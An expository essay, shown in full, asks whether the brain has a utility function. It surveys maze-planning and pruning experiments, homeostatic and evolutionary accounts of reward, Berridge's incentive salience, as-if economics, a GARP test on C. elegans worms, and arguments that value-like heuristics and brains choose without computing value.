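To test the formula, the researchers asked people to steer a dot through mazes on a screen. Each step subtracts 1 from the score, as does each obstacle a person thinks about. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles and the shortest route takes 12 steps. Someone who ignores every obstacle plans a straight line and gets stuck against one of them. The model gives later steps slightly less weight, so an endless series of wasted steps scores about −100. Someone who thinks about only the two obstacles that block the way finds the shortest route and scores about −12 − 2 = −14. Thinking about all seven leads to the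 same route but scores about −12 − 7 = −19, so the ideal planner would think about only those two.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted which obstacles they would report noticing. Since people might just notice whatever is near their path, Ho and colleagues then designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still determined which route was best. They showed 78 people pairs of obstacles and asked which one in each pair had been in the maze. The formula predicted which obstacles people would remember with greater accuracy and confidence.

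Two other groups did no planning. One looked at the same patterns for the same length of time, and the other collected crumbs along a path that an earlier participant had taken. What these groups remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered. Ho and colleagues also compared the formula with ten other predictors, including distance from the route and the side effects of an ordinary search for a path. On each of the nine measures, dropping the formula from the analysis worsened the fit the most or second most.

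These are good reasons to think that people simplify problems in a way that suits their goals, but weaker evidence about how they do it. The researchers' program tried every set of obstacles, which meant 128 sets in a maze with seven obstacles, and solved the maze for each one. This takes far more work than solving the full maze once, so people can't be saving effort this way, and Ho and colleagues say that it does not describe the mental process. For now the formula is an as-if model of simplification. The experimenters also decided what counted as a good outcome, so the results support the claim that the brain plans with a simplified model but don't test whether it learns utilities.

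### Pruning the tree

A planner can also save effort by not looking far ahead. With two choices at each step, there are 256 possible sequences of eight steps. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how people reduce the number of sequences they consider. Their 46 volunteers pressed one of two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, and every move won or lost a known amount. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. Large gains sometimes came right after large losses.

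The volunteers tended to stop considering a sequence once they reached a large loss. Huys and colleagues modelled this as a search that can end at any step, but is more likely to end after a large loss, and that counts everything beyond that point as zero. Suppose a loss of 70 is followed by a gain of 140, for a total of 70. If the search ends at the loss half the time, the sequence's estimated value averages −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0, so an alternative worth 20 looks better.

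Forty of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop searching after a large loss than elsewhere. A model in which people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model, which included this pruning and an attraction to boxes associated with past gains, predicted 91%. With one move left, people took a loss of 20 instead of a gain of 20 on about 40% of trials because the losing move led to a box where they had often gone on to win.

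Pruning lost people no money in the group with losses of 140, because they could always avoid those losses by an equally good route. People pruned just as much in the other two groups, where it cost them money. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex and not a calculated way to save effort. This fits poorly with the maze results, where people seemed to leave out only what they could safely ignore. The brain may simplify well in some respects and badly in others, and the maze task contained no painful losses that could set off a reflex.

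### Is it still maximizing if the model is wrong?

Expected utility theory doesn't require true beliefs. If the walker thinks rain is likely and takes her umbrella, she has maximized expected utility even if the sun shines all day. Likewise, a planner whose model contains a false probability can still maximize expected utility.

Leaving out something one knows is different. The woman with the coffee table knows that the couch is there, and the people in the maze experiments could see every obstacle. Their plans were the best available under their construals, but not necessarily given everything they knew. This still counts as maximizing utility if the effort they saved was worth the risk of a worse plan, as the formula of Ho and colleagues requires. That reasoning does not apply to the volunteers who pruned to their own disadvantage. How close to the ideal a brain must come to count as computing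 utility is a further, partly philosophical question.

Someone with fixed utilities can also make inconsistent choices if her model of the world changes. Suppose a tenant compares a cheap flat far from her work with an expensive one next to it. The lower rent is worth 5 to her, and the long commute is worth −8. If she thinks about both, the cheap flat scores −3 and the expensive one scores 0, so she takes the expensive one. If an advertisement leads her to think only about rent, the cheap flat scores 5 and she takes that. Her utilities for rent and commuting are the same in both cases, but no single utility function over the two flats fits both choices. Inconsistent choices are therefore not enough to refute this view, which makes it harder to test.

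Mistakes in the model can also look like unusual preferences. Suppose someone refuses a loss of 100 that leads to a gain of 140. She may have stopped thinking at the loss and so valued the sequence at −100. Or she may have considered both but weighed the loss as if it were 240, which also gives −100. Huys and colleagues could separate the two explanations only by fitting many choices at once. They found that people weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but that this did not account for pruning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) addresses the same problem in driving. A driver who is overtaking may plan correctly for the car she is passing but ignore another car in the passing lane. The paper uses people's behaviour to infer what they paid attention to.

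### Where rewards come from

A programmer who trains a machine to play a video game can use the score as the reward. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, point out that animals get no such score from the world. When an animal tastes an apple or feels an embrace, its brain has to determine how good that is. They call this problem the "reward paradox". If the brain contains a utility function, we still need to explain why it assigns the utilities it does.

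One explanation starts from the body's needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's condition as a list of quantities, such as its water, glucose and temperature, each with an ideal level or *setpoint*. Its *drive* D is a measure of how far it is from all the setpoints together:

D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

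Here hᵢ is the current level of the i-th quantity and h*ᵢ is its setpoint, while n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward of an outcome that changes the body from H to H + K is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that lacks only water has a drive equal to the square of its deficit. If it is 10 units short, a drink of 2 units lowers the drive from 100 to 64, for a reward of 36. If it is 4 units short, the same drink lowers the drive from 16 to 4, for a reward of 12. If it is not short of water, the drink takes it past the setpoint, for a reward of −4. The two-lever example assumed that water loses value after the animal drinks, and this formula explains why. Each further unit of water also brings a smaller reward than the last, as Bernoulli thought each further ducat did.

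The reward from water also depends on the animal's other needs. If the animal that is 4 units short of water is also 4 units short of food, the drink lowers its drive from about 22.6 to 16.5, so the reward is about 6 instead of 12. In economic terms, minus D is a utility function over states of the body, and reward is the change in that utility.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximizes these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints, provided that it discounts the future. In discrete steps, the proof takes one line. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

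Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so when γ is less than 1, it can make the left side larger only by making the discounted deviations on the right smaller. When γ equals 1, everything between the first and last moments cancels, and an animal that nearly dies of thirst before drinking does as well as one that drinks at once. On this theory, then, impatience (a γ below 1) helps to keep animals alive.

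The theory also explains how animals can prepare for a need before it arises. In one experiment, animals got the same signal each day before receiving alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Simulated animals that learned from drive reduction behaved the same way.

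But bodily need can't be the only source of reward. Juechems and Summerfield note that animals keep eating after food has been put directly into their stomachs, and that they drink saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the brain may use taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce the drive, and that these estimates can be wrong.

### What evolution would favour

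Evolution has produced people who care about food, sex and much else, rather than only about their number of descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show that caring only about descendants would be best for a creature that fully understood the world. Real creatures don't know how eating a carrot affects their fertility and can't find out by trial and error in time, so they do better if they simply like carrots.

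In the model, a creature can accept an opportunity, such as a meal, or turn it down. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. It doesn't know either number, but it has an estimate δ of the difference between them. Success gives it a utility of 1 and eating gives it a utility of y, so it eats whenever y + δ is greater than 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best y satisfies

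E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

The creature should be indifferent to eating exactly when eating does not change its real chances on average. If its estimates are right in these borderline cases, the best y is 0, no matter how valuable food is.

Suppose a creature knows its exact chance of success if it eats a meal, but not if it refuses. Its estimates of its chance if it refuses are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the true chance is always 1/3. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that when the creature estimates that eating will change its chance by t, the true change averages 1/6 + t/2. This average is zero when t is −1/3, so the best y is 1/3. The creature should like eating enough to accept a meal that it thinks will lower its chance of success by almost 1/3.

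Utility in this model compensates for errors in the creature's beliefs. A creature with the same biological interests but more accurate beliefs would therefore need different utilities. This complicates the division between a reward function that determines what an animal pursues and a model of the world that determines how to get it, because selection would shape the two together.

Samuelson and Swinkels also show that selection can favour utilities that depend on the alternatives. A hunter may judge the dangers of a hunt quite well, but people are poor at judging how likely a famine is next year. Selection may therefore favour feeling worse about leaving a visible steak uneaten, but feeling no such regret about a hunt one never went on. Their example is cashews, which are hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. A classical utility function gives "no cashews"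 the same number in both cases. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, a well-evolved brain would often not have a classical utility function, although their argument is about what selection would favour and they did not measure brains.

### Goals set for the occasion

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea of a setpoint to goals that people adopt for themselves rather than get from hunger or natural selection. A high school student who tried to plan her whole life would have too many possible futures to compare. They suggest that she instead picks a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and values each action by how much closer it brings her to that goal. Studying for an exam then becomes rewarding because it leads towards law school. They see a similar pattern in taxi drivers who go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful.

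Juechems and Summerfield present the theory as an alternative to a common currency. They propose that the brain tracks needs and goals along separate dimensions and responds to whichever is most pressing. In an experiment by Juechems and others, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Their choices depended about equally on how many animals were on offer and on which kind they had fewer of. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that the experiment ultimately converted both animals into money. Their equations also combine the dimensions into one overall distance and define reward as the reduction in that distance. Because reward is then a single number, the theory is closer to a common currency than it first appears. But the scale is not fixed, because the value of another lion depends on how many elephants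 a person already has.

If people set new goals for each occasion, their utility function may change each time, and their model of the world may change with it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* proposes that goals determine which features of the world the brain represents, so a hungry traveller and a lost one would have different models of the same street. The theory must also explain how the student came to prefer law to medicine. If she compared their expected values, she did some of the planning that the goal was supposed to spare her.

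### When valuation systems disagree

Muehlhauser's post presents the most obvious difficulty with finding a single utility function in the brain. It draws on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan to describe three systems that each assign values to actions. Besides the model-based and model-free systems, there is a *Pavlovian* system, which produces built-in reactions such as approaching food and recoiling from pain. Animals approach food even when an experimenter makes it move away as they advance and come nearer as they retreat.

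Only the model-based system resembles a utility function. Muehlhauser suggested that people might have a "hidden" utility function that would appear if the two systems that need less computation did not interfere. He was interested in this because of a proposal to build AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He also reported Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that love and friendship might turn out to be in the other two systems. *Models of morality* gives this worry some support. It uses the same three systems to explain moral judgement, and on its account a person may be reluctant to push someone because pushing people has turned out badly in the past, which is a model-free value.

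Muehlhauser said that nobody knew whether the model-based system used a coherent utility function. One reader of the post complained that researchers seemed to infer the three systems mainly from behaviour, with little direct evidence from the brain. Another doubted that the systems were separate, since a plan can include steps that someone takes only because they worked last time. The argument from evolution is another reason for caution, because selection acted on what the systems did together, so the rewards used in planning may be good for an animal only when the other two systems are also at work.

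Some contributors to LessWrong use "utility function" more loosely, to mean any abstract ranking of possible futures that a brain's learning roughly serves. An evolved animal's utility function might then be tied to its long-term reproductive success, even if its brain contains no single scale of value. This definition avoids the problem of conflicting systems, but it no longer treats the utility function as a quantity in brain tissue.

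A more substantial reply is Sripada's meta-level currency, which the brain uses to value the systems themselves. Besides the experiments on planning and incentives, he cites work by Amitai Shenhav, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues on the *expected value of control*. In their theory, people put more deliberate effort into a task when they have signs, such as recent mistakes or surprising results, that the effort will be worthwhile. Researchers have not settled how the brain arbitrates between the systems. Each system might produce an answer before the brain picks one, or the brain might pick a system first and use only that. Or all the systems might run at once, with the brain using the first answer unless some check overrules it.

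The reply shows that conflict between systems is compatible with a single reward function, because the brain could judge every system by the rewards it brings. The reply works best when the systems compete. Pruning does not fit this pattern, because the Pavlovian reaction stops the planning before it reaches the gain beyond the loss, so the brain has no separate recommendation to compare with the reflex. People also kept pruning when it reduced their rewards, although good arbitration should have taught them to stop.

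### Wanting and predicted value

Every version of the view so far assumes that an animal wants an outcome as much as it expects the outcome to be good. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, rejects this assumption. He calls the motivational pull of a reward or its cue *incentive salience*, or "wanting", and Berridge (2023) argues that wanting and prediction have different brain mechanisms. Wanting can therefore differ from what an animal has learned, and can even make the animal desire something that it remembers and predicts to be bad. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to earlier psychologists who held that a cue's pull depends on the animal's current bodily state, so the smell of food attracts a hungry animal far more than a full one.

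His best-known evidence comes from an experiment with salt. Each time a metal lever briefly appeared, rats then received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. They found the water disgusting and learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then made the rats severely short of salt for the first time in their lives and showed them the lever again. The rats rushed to it and gnawed it, although they had not yet tasted salt while deprived of it.

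Cached values can't explain this, because the lever's past outcomes had been bad and nothing had happened to improve its value. Multiplying the cached value by a positive factor for bodily need wouldn't help either, since a value of −5 would stay negative. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes related experiments in which salt-deprived rats drank a plain bitter or sour solution because it had once come mixed with salt. These rats also hadn't tasted salt while they needed it.

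A planner with the right reward function could do the same thing. If the lever predicts salt and the body lacks salt, a model-based system should immediately compute a positive value for the lever. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the reward changes sign, from −4 for a rat with no deficit to 12 for a rat that is 4 units short, when each receives 2 units of salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies their theory to the dopamine signals of rats that need salt. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports the kind of signals the theory has to explain. Dopamine neurons in normal rats fired below their usual rate at the taste of salt, and in salt-deprived rats they fired more strongly than they had for sugar.

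Those recordings show that the reward of salt changes once it is on the tongue. It is harder to explain how the rats could know about the change before tasting it, since the thirsty rats in the incentive-learning experiments had no such foresight about sugar-water. One possible explanation is that salt is special. According to the study of dopamine neurons, it is the only food known to act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's needs, so rats may have an inborn ability to recognize when they need it. Another possible explanation is that the tasks engaged different systems. The thirsty rats had to choose an action for the sake of its outcome, but the salt-deprived rats only had to approach a cue, which is typical Pavlovian behaviour. If the second explanation is right, the Pavlovian system has information about bodily needs that the planner lacks, and it is less crude than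 Muehlhauser's account suggests.

The experiment doesn't show what the rats predicted. If they expected the salt to taste as disgusting as before and wanted it anyway, Berridge is right. If they somehow expected it to be good this time, wanting and predicted value changed together. The philosophical article *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* argues that to desire something is to expect, in a certain way, that it will be rewarding, so an animal can hardly want something without predicting reward. On this view, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs of juice, and the rats' excitement at the lever would already count as expecting a reward. But this definition doesn't settle the disagreement, because such an expectation could still conflict with what the animal remembers.

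If wanting can depart from prediction, the model-based formula describes the wrong quantity. It gives the value an animal should expect from an action, but another process, sensitive to cues and the state of the body, determines how strongly the animal is drawn to that action. A researcher who defined utility as whatever drives choice would then have to look for it in wanting, and nobody has shown that wanting is an average over predicted outcomes.

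## The view that utility only describes behaviour

Berridge and the defenders of planning disagree about which process in the brain moves an animal to act. Many economists think their theory doesn't depend on the answer, because a model that treats people as if they maximized utility can predict their choices equally well whatever is going on in their heads.

Milton Friedman's example was an expert billiards player. We can predict the player's shots by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly by eye, and calculates instantly. Nobody thinks he really does this. In a passage that Evonomics quotes, Friedman says he trusts the hypothesis because a player who couldn't get essentially the same result "in some way or other" wouldn't be an expert.

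Players whose shots stray far from the formulas lose, so the ones we call experts play roughly as the formulas predict, however they manage it. This reasoning gives no grounds for expecting the formulas to fit a beginner. An economist who applies it to shoppers or investors has to identify something that corrects or weeds out bad choices, such as competition between firms or the experience of losing money.

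### Economics without the brain

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, economic theorists at Princeton, took this position further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay that economists were already debating in 2006. It disputes neuroeconomists' claims that evidence about the body and mind can count for or against economic models, and that economists should measure welfare by a "true utility" that reflects what makes people happy, instead of the utility they infer from choices.

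Gul and Pesendorfer accept that brain research may suggest hypotheses to economists, as the economics blog Noahpinion (2015) points out. But according to *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* (Harrison and Ross, 2010), Gul and Pesendorfer would allow a model to include only factors that affect *what* a person chooses, not those that affect only *how* she chooses it. A model of a shopper could include the price of juice but not the firing rates of her neurons.

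Suppose a scan showed that nothing in the shopper's brain tracked the value of juice. Wu and Glimcher's theory would be wrong about her, but the scan wouldn't count against an economist's model that still predicted how much juice she buys when the price doubles. Nor would finding a perfect value signal in her brain make up for bad predictions of her purchases. A review on the economics site Econlib (2006) compares this argument to rejecting a claim that a study of cats has disproved a theorem about prime numbers. The reviewer considers such a rejection perfectly sensible when two fields really are about different things, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics separate by definition.

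Harrison and Ross make a similar complaint in more detail. Gul and Pesendorfer base their rule on what economists do, but economists use interest rates, which summarize a process of trading among many people. The rule therefore excludes only processes inside the skull, which Harrison and Ross call "a mere prejudice". They add that economists increasingly estimate models with parameters for how choices come about, because people differ. For example, some people discount the future more steeply than others, and a model that assumes everyone discounts the future in the same way fits the data worse.

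These objections show that economists may study what happens inside the head if it helps them, but not that they must, or that we can infer what happens there from a successful utility model.

### What a representation theorem establishes

Decision theorists infer utilities from preferences, as Fumagalli (2011) notes in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics*. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Afriat therefore don't prove that people who choose consistently have utilities in their heads. If an economist assigns Bangkok a higher utility than Amsterdam because a traveller prefers it, he can't then use the higher utility to explain her preference.

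The theorems also do not establish which arithmetic, if any, a person performs. Suppose a shopper's choices fit a function that multiplies her number of juices by her number of bags of chips. Three of each scores 9, so she prefers that bundle to two juices and four bags, which scores 8. Adding the logarithms of the two amounts ranks bundles that contain both goods the same way, because the sum is the logarithm of the product and rises with it. One shopper might multiply, another might add logarithms, and a third might consult a memorized list of bundles in the same order of preference. All three would make the same purchases, and the theorems would apply equally to each.

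### The triviality argument

Even choices with no pattern fit some utility function. Suppose a walker takes her umbrella on Monday, leaves it at home on Tuesday and takes it again on Wednesday, although the three mornings are alike. A function that assigns 1 to each thing she did and 0 to each thing she could have done instead fits all her choices.

| Morning | Taking the umbrella | Leaving it | What she did |
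|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | Took it |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | Left it |
| Wednesday | 1 | 0 | Took it |

She has maximized this function. She could have behaved in eight ways over the three mornings, and the same recipe gives a function for each. It would also work for someone who tossed a coin every morning, and for a stone, which scores 1 for staying where it is. Since the recipe works for any behaviour, we learn nothing about her from the claim that she maximizes some utility function. We can't use the claim to predict what she will do on Thursday either, because a function that gives 1 to taking the umbrella that day and one that gives 1 to leaving it both fit everything she has done so far.

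The recipe works because the scores can depend on the day and on the act itself. One way to give the claim content, therefore, is to require that the same outcome always get the same score. A function with separate scores for each week would fit the purchases of the shopper who violated GARP, but no increasing function of juice and chips alone would. GARP has content because it does not allow the scores to change from week to week.

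Limiting the number of adjustable parameters also helps. A function with twenty adjustable parameters can fit any twenty choices, but one with two can easily fail. Volz and Gigerenzer, in *The Brain is not "as-if"*, make this point about prospect theory, a modified version of expected utility theory that treats gains and losses differently. Prospect theory has five adjustable parameters, so it fits past choices better than the original theory.

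The most demanding requirement is to predict new choices. A researcher can fit a utility function to a random half of someone's choices and test whether it predicts the other half, preferably against other theories. Volz and Gigerenzer cite a review by Daniel Friedman and Shyam Sunder of sixty years of research on risky choice, which found no utility functions that were useful for predicting new choices. If the review is right, the as-if view has a serious problem, because its only defence of utility is that it predicts choices. However, the review concerns risky choice, so it doesn't show that utility functions fail for shoppers who know exactly what they are buying.

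Volz and Gigerenzer think neuroscientists have made matters worse by looking in the brain for quantities that economists never said were there. Finding signals for the size and probability of a reward, for example, would not show that the brain multiplies the two, since heuristics such as the priority heuristic use both without multiplying them.

### A worm that passes the test

Testing an animal with very few neurons can help show what it takes for behaviour to fit a utility function. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) applied GARP to a microscopic worm with only 302 neurons. The researchers included Glimcher and William Harbaugh, who had earlier tested schoolchildren's choices of chips and juice.

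The worms chose between two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes them grow faster. A vacuum clamp held each worm at the border between two streams of liquid, one for each food, and left its head free to swing from side to side. The worm eats by contracting its throat, and electrodes counted these contractions, called pumps. The experimenters treated pumps as money. Halving the density of a food doubled its price, because a worm needed twice as many pumps to swallow the same number of bacteria. A pump spent in one stream could not be spent in the other, so the worm faced the same kind of trade-off as a shopper on a budget.

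Katzen and colleagues tested 203 worms at seven combinations of food densities, for 12 minutes each. About half of the worms had previously spent a day with both foods and could learn which was better. At equal densities, all groups preferred the better food, and the experienced worms preferred it more strongly. When the better food was dilute enough, both kinds of worm made most of their feeding pumps in the other food.

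The average choices contained no violations of GARP. They also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = (βhᵖ + (1 − β)mᵖ)^(1/p)

Here h and m are the amounts of high- and medium-quality food, β is the weight on the better food, and p controls how far one food can replace the other. Experience raised both β and p. The function describes seven data points with two parameters, which is reasonably compact, so the worms' behaviour passes one of the tests for content.

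GARP was an easy test here. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms choosing at random would have an 87% chance of passing it at those seven combinations of prices, compared with 6% on a standard set of eleven. They didn't test worms on the larger set, but they used a curve fitted to the original data to estimate that the worms would pass with a probability of at least 98%. Each worm also faced only one combination of prices, so the results show that the average worm is consistent, but no individual worm has passed the test.

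The researchers explain the prediction with a short proof. Suppose worms never spend a smaller share of their pumps on the better food as it becomes relatively cheaper. To violate GARP with two foods, they would have to face two budgets that allow overlapping ranges of meals, and eat more of the better food under the budget that makes it relatively more expensive. This is impossible if the share never falls, so any animal with this simple pattern satisfies GARP.

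The proof holds even if the share of pumps a worm makes in each stream never changes. Imagine a worm that can't smell or taste, and swings its head evenly so that half of its pumps land in each stream. If the densities of the foods are 3 and 1 and it spends a share s of its pumps in the denser stream, it eats amounts in proportion to 3s and 1 − s. Their product is largest when s is one half, and the same is true at any other densities. This worm would maximize a utility function, the product of the two amounts, without responding to its food. The real worms did respond to food density and experience, but they could have passed GARP without doing so.

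Katzen and colleagues also found that worms pumped at almost the same rate in both streams, so their preferences came from how long their heads stayed on each side. They bent their heads further towards the food they preferred. The researchers recorded from AWC, one of 12 pairs of sensory neurons near the worm's head that respond to chemicals from bacteria. AWC became active within seconds when the food changed from better to worse, and earlier experiments had shown that activating it cuts a head bend short. Worms with a mutation that impairs AWC and one other pair of neurons still preferred the better food, but experience had no detectable effect on their preferences.

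In the proposed mechanism, some sensory neurons cut head bends short when food gets worse, and others extend them when it gets better. As long as their combined effect grows with the relative density of the better food, the worm spends more time on the side with that food and satisfies GARP. The researchers haven't yet tested this model on the whole circuit.

They did test whether AWC represents utility. Its activity did not rise with the utility of the meal the worms chose or with how strongly they preferred the better food. It also did not match the value of either food on offer or any of more than a dozen related quantities. Activity was highest when the densities were about equal and so gave a worm no help in choosing. The researchers therefore suggest that AWC signals changes in food quality relative to past experience.

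The result fits the as-if view because it shows how an animal could satisfy GARP just by steering. A realist can reply that AWC is only one of the relevant neurons and that the circuit as a whole may represent value. The bias in the worm's head bends somewhat resembles a value signal, since it reflects both quality and density and changes with learning. But it compares the two sides instead of giving each food its own number. Nobody knows what the worms would be maximizing, either. Katzen and colleagues rule out the total amount of food and a simple measure of growth, because maximizing either would have made worms feed almost entirely on the denser food at nearly every price. The worms may eat some of both because they prefer variety, because they are searching for something better, or because they cannot stop their heads from swinging.

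### Heuristics that imitate utility

A heuristic can reproduce a utility model's choices exactly. Steven Piantadosi and Benjamin Hayden showed this in 2015 for choices between two gambles, building on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Padoa-Schioppa summarizes their heuristic as choosing based only on the attribute on which the gambles differ most.

The algebra is short. Let P and R be the average probability and the average reward of the two gambles, and let p and r be half the differences between them. Gamble 1 offers a chance P + p of winning R + r, and gamble 2 offers a chance P − p of winning R − r. Multiplying these out shows that gamble 1 has the higher expected reward exactly when

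p/P + r/R > 0

If the two attributes favour different gambles, the larger relative difference decides. Suppose gamble 1 offers a 60% chance of 5 drops of juice and gamble 2 a 40% chance of 9 drops. The expected rewards are 3 and 3.6 drops, so gamble 2 is better. The relative difference in probability is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in favour of gamble 1, and the relative difference in reward is 2/7, or about 0.29, in favour of gamble 2, so the rule also selects gamble 2. A chooser who looked only at the reward would make the same choice without working out what either gamble was worth.

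Piantadosi and Hayden argued that the same might be true of signals in the brain, so neurons that seem to encode value might instead be part of a heuristic. Padoa-Schioppa objected that most of the evidence for value signals comes from choices between different kinds of goods, and that there is no relative difference to calculate between two flavours. He also gave the example of lottery tickets that cost money, where utility is the expected prize minus the price and the algebra above doesn't apply.

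Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Response*, answered that a chooser could look up a number for each flavour, as Padoa-Schioppa's own model of juice choice assumes. For the monkey that treats one drop of grape as equal to three of apple, the flavour scores could be 3 for grape and 1 for apple, a relative difference of 1/2 in favour of grape. If the monkey chooses between one drop of grape and two of apple, the relative difference in quantity is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, in favour of apple. The flavour difference is larger, so the monkey takes the grape. With six drops of apple, the quantity difference is 2.5/3.5, or about 0.71, so it takes the apple. With three drops, both differences are 1/2 and the monkey is indifferent, as a utility model predicts.

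They dealt with the lottery tickets by rearranging the equation again. If c is half the difference in price, ticket 1 is better exactly when p/P + r/R is greater than c/(PR). Here, too, the chooser never computes a utility for either ticket.

The reply shows that comparing utilities isn't the only way to produce these choices. But the heuristic has become more like the theory it was supposed to replace. A score of 3 for grape and 1 for apple is a stored measure of how good each juice is, and the rule for lottery tickets combines probability, reward and price into a single comparison. The chooser avoids only computing a separate total for each option. Piantadosi and Hayden also accept that their method doesn't apply when a choice process never gives each attribute a number. Utility models still have a problem, though, because we cannot tell from choices alone which of two algebraically equivalent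 procedures produced them.

### Fumagalli's case against "true utility"

Some neuroeconomists want to replace the economists' utility with something they can measure in the brain. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, argues that this would be a mistake. He distinguishes *decision utility*, which represents preferences, from *experienced utility*, which is how pleasant or painful something feels, and from *neural utility*, a value signal in a particular part of the brain. He calls the last two "true utility".

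Experienced utility is hard to measure, and people often don't choose the option that gives them the most of it. If Adam says he "really liked" an apple and Eve says she "liked" hers, he may have enjoyed his more or he may just use stronger words. People also remember an unpleasant episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, so adding milder discomfort at the end can make the memory less bad even though it increases the total discomfort. It isn't obvious whether an economist should count the discomfort people felt at the time or the discomfort they remember.

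Fumagalli (2011) argues against neural utility on the grounds that researchers can identify a value signal only by its correlation with choices or with reports of satisfaction, so it is unclear how the signal could correct either. He quotes the economist Douglas Bernheim, who asked why anyone would use a brain scan to predict a person's answers to questions about happiness when they could just ask her. This objection is weaker than it looks. People must first have judged thermometers by whether they rose when it felt hot, but a good thermometer can now correct someone who misjudges the temperature because their hands are cold. Similarly, a brain signal that researchers had checked against many choices could tell them something new about a case in which the choices were unclear.

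Fumagalli's argument from *underdetermination* is stronger. The same recordings often fit several theories of how the brain computes value. Activity at one moment might reflect what a person feels now, what she expects to feel, or some combination of feelings over time. Different rewards can involve different brain circuits, and areas that seem to compute value also do other things. Even if researchers overcame these problems, he thinks economists would have no reason to replace a mathematical summary of preferences with a firing rate, however closely the two were related.

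His conclusion is about what economists should mean by utility. He accepts that evidence from the brain can rule out some models of choice, such as learning models that don't fit what we know about dopamine. Someone could agree with all of his criticisms and still think that the brain computes values, as long as she didn't claim that economists had always meant those values by "utility".

### The realist reply

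Friedman's phrase "in some way or other" leaves unspecified what a realist wants to know, which is how the players choose their shots. Suppose one billiards player has a good feel for how the balls move, while another has memorized several hundred positions. Both play well on an ordinary table, and the same formulas predict their shots. On a table with livelier cushions, the player with the good feel might soon adjust, but the memorizer would have to start again. Someone could predict this difference from knowing how each man played, but not from the formulas alone.

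The worm study supports this reply, although its main result suits the as-if view. The utility function describes what the worms ate, and the pattern of their head bends helps explain why it fits. That pattern also suggests where the description might fail. Katzen and colleagues showed consistency only for steering by head bends, so other parts of foraging, such as slowing down on reaching food, may not follow the same function. A realist about mechanisms doesn't have to believe that the mechanism is a utility calculation.

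Sometimes the explanation for orderly behaviour lies outside the brain. Harrison and Ross describe a 1993 simulation by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder in which computer traders made random bids, except that they never offered to trade at a loss. Their markets were about as efficient as markets with human traders, because the efficiency came mostly from the rules of trading. An investor may likewise trade about as often as is optimal under a utility model because brokers' fees and other people's results lead her to do so. Orderly behaviour in a market is therefore weak evidence that the people in it value things in an orderly way.

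The realist has a better case when a change in the brain makes choices less orderly while the prices and rules stay the same. Katzen and colleagues mention research that used Afriat's measure of consistency and found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobes chose less consistently. A theory about choices alone can describe this loss of consistency but gives no reason to expect it.

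## The view that the brain chooses without computing value

Piantadosi and Hayden had shown that a chooser could imitate a utility maximizer without computing a total for either gamble. In 2021 Hayden and Yael Niv, a psychologist and neuroscientist at Princeton, argued that brains usually choose without computing such totals. Hayden and Niv accept that people have preferences and that the activity of many neurons rises with value. They dispute the usual explanation that those neurons encode value, and their objection depends on how they define "value".

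Hayden and Niv define value as a single number for the worth of a particular item or outcome. The number must be cardinal and in a common currency, and it must not depend on the alternatives. Suppose some cells fire fast for salad when the alternative is pie, but slowly when the alternative is soup. By this definition they don't represent the value of salad, because their firing already reflects a comparison. The definition is narrow, but it fits what Padoa-Schioppa attributes to the orbitofrontal cortex, and Hayden and Niv know of no neuroeconomic model in which the brain uses only an ordinal scale.

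They argue that the brain does not use value of this kind *by default*, though they grant that it can calculate values when it needs to. An extremely thirsty person will take an orange over a car, and someone who has to cross town will take the car, but neither has to work out what an orange is worth. Exact values would help mainly when two options are nearly equal, and even then a person can pick at random, follow a rule or repeat an earlier choice.

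Hayden and Niv also think people are bad at comparing unlike goods. Their example is shoppers who spend so long choosing a brand of tuna that, at their own rate of pay, the time is worth more than the best choice could save. This is weak evidence against a common scale, because a brain with a perfect scale for time and money could make the same mistake if it couldn't predict how long the comparison would take.

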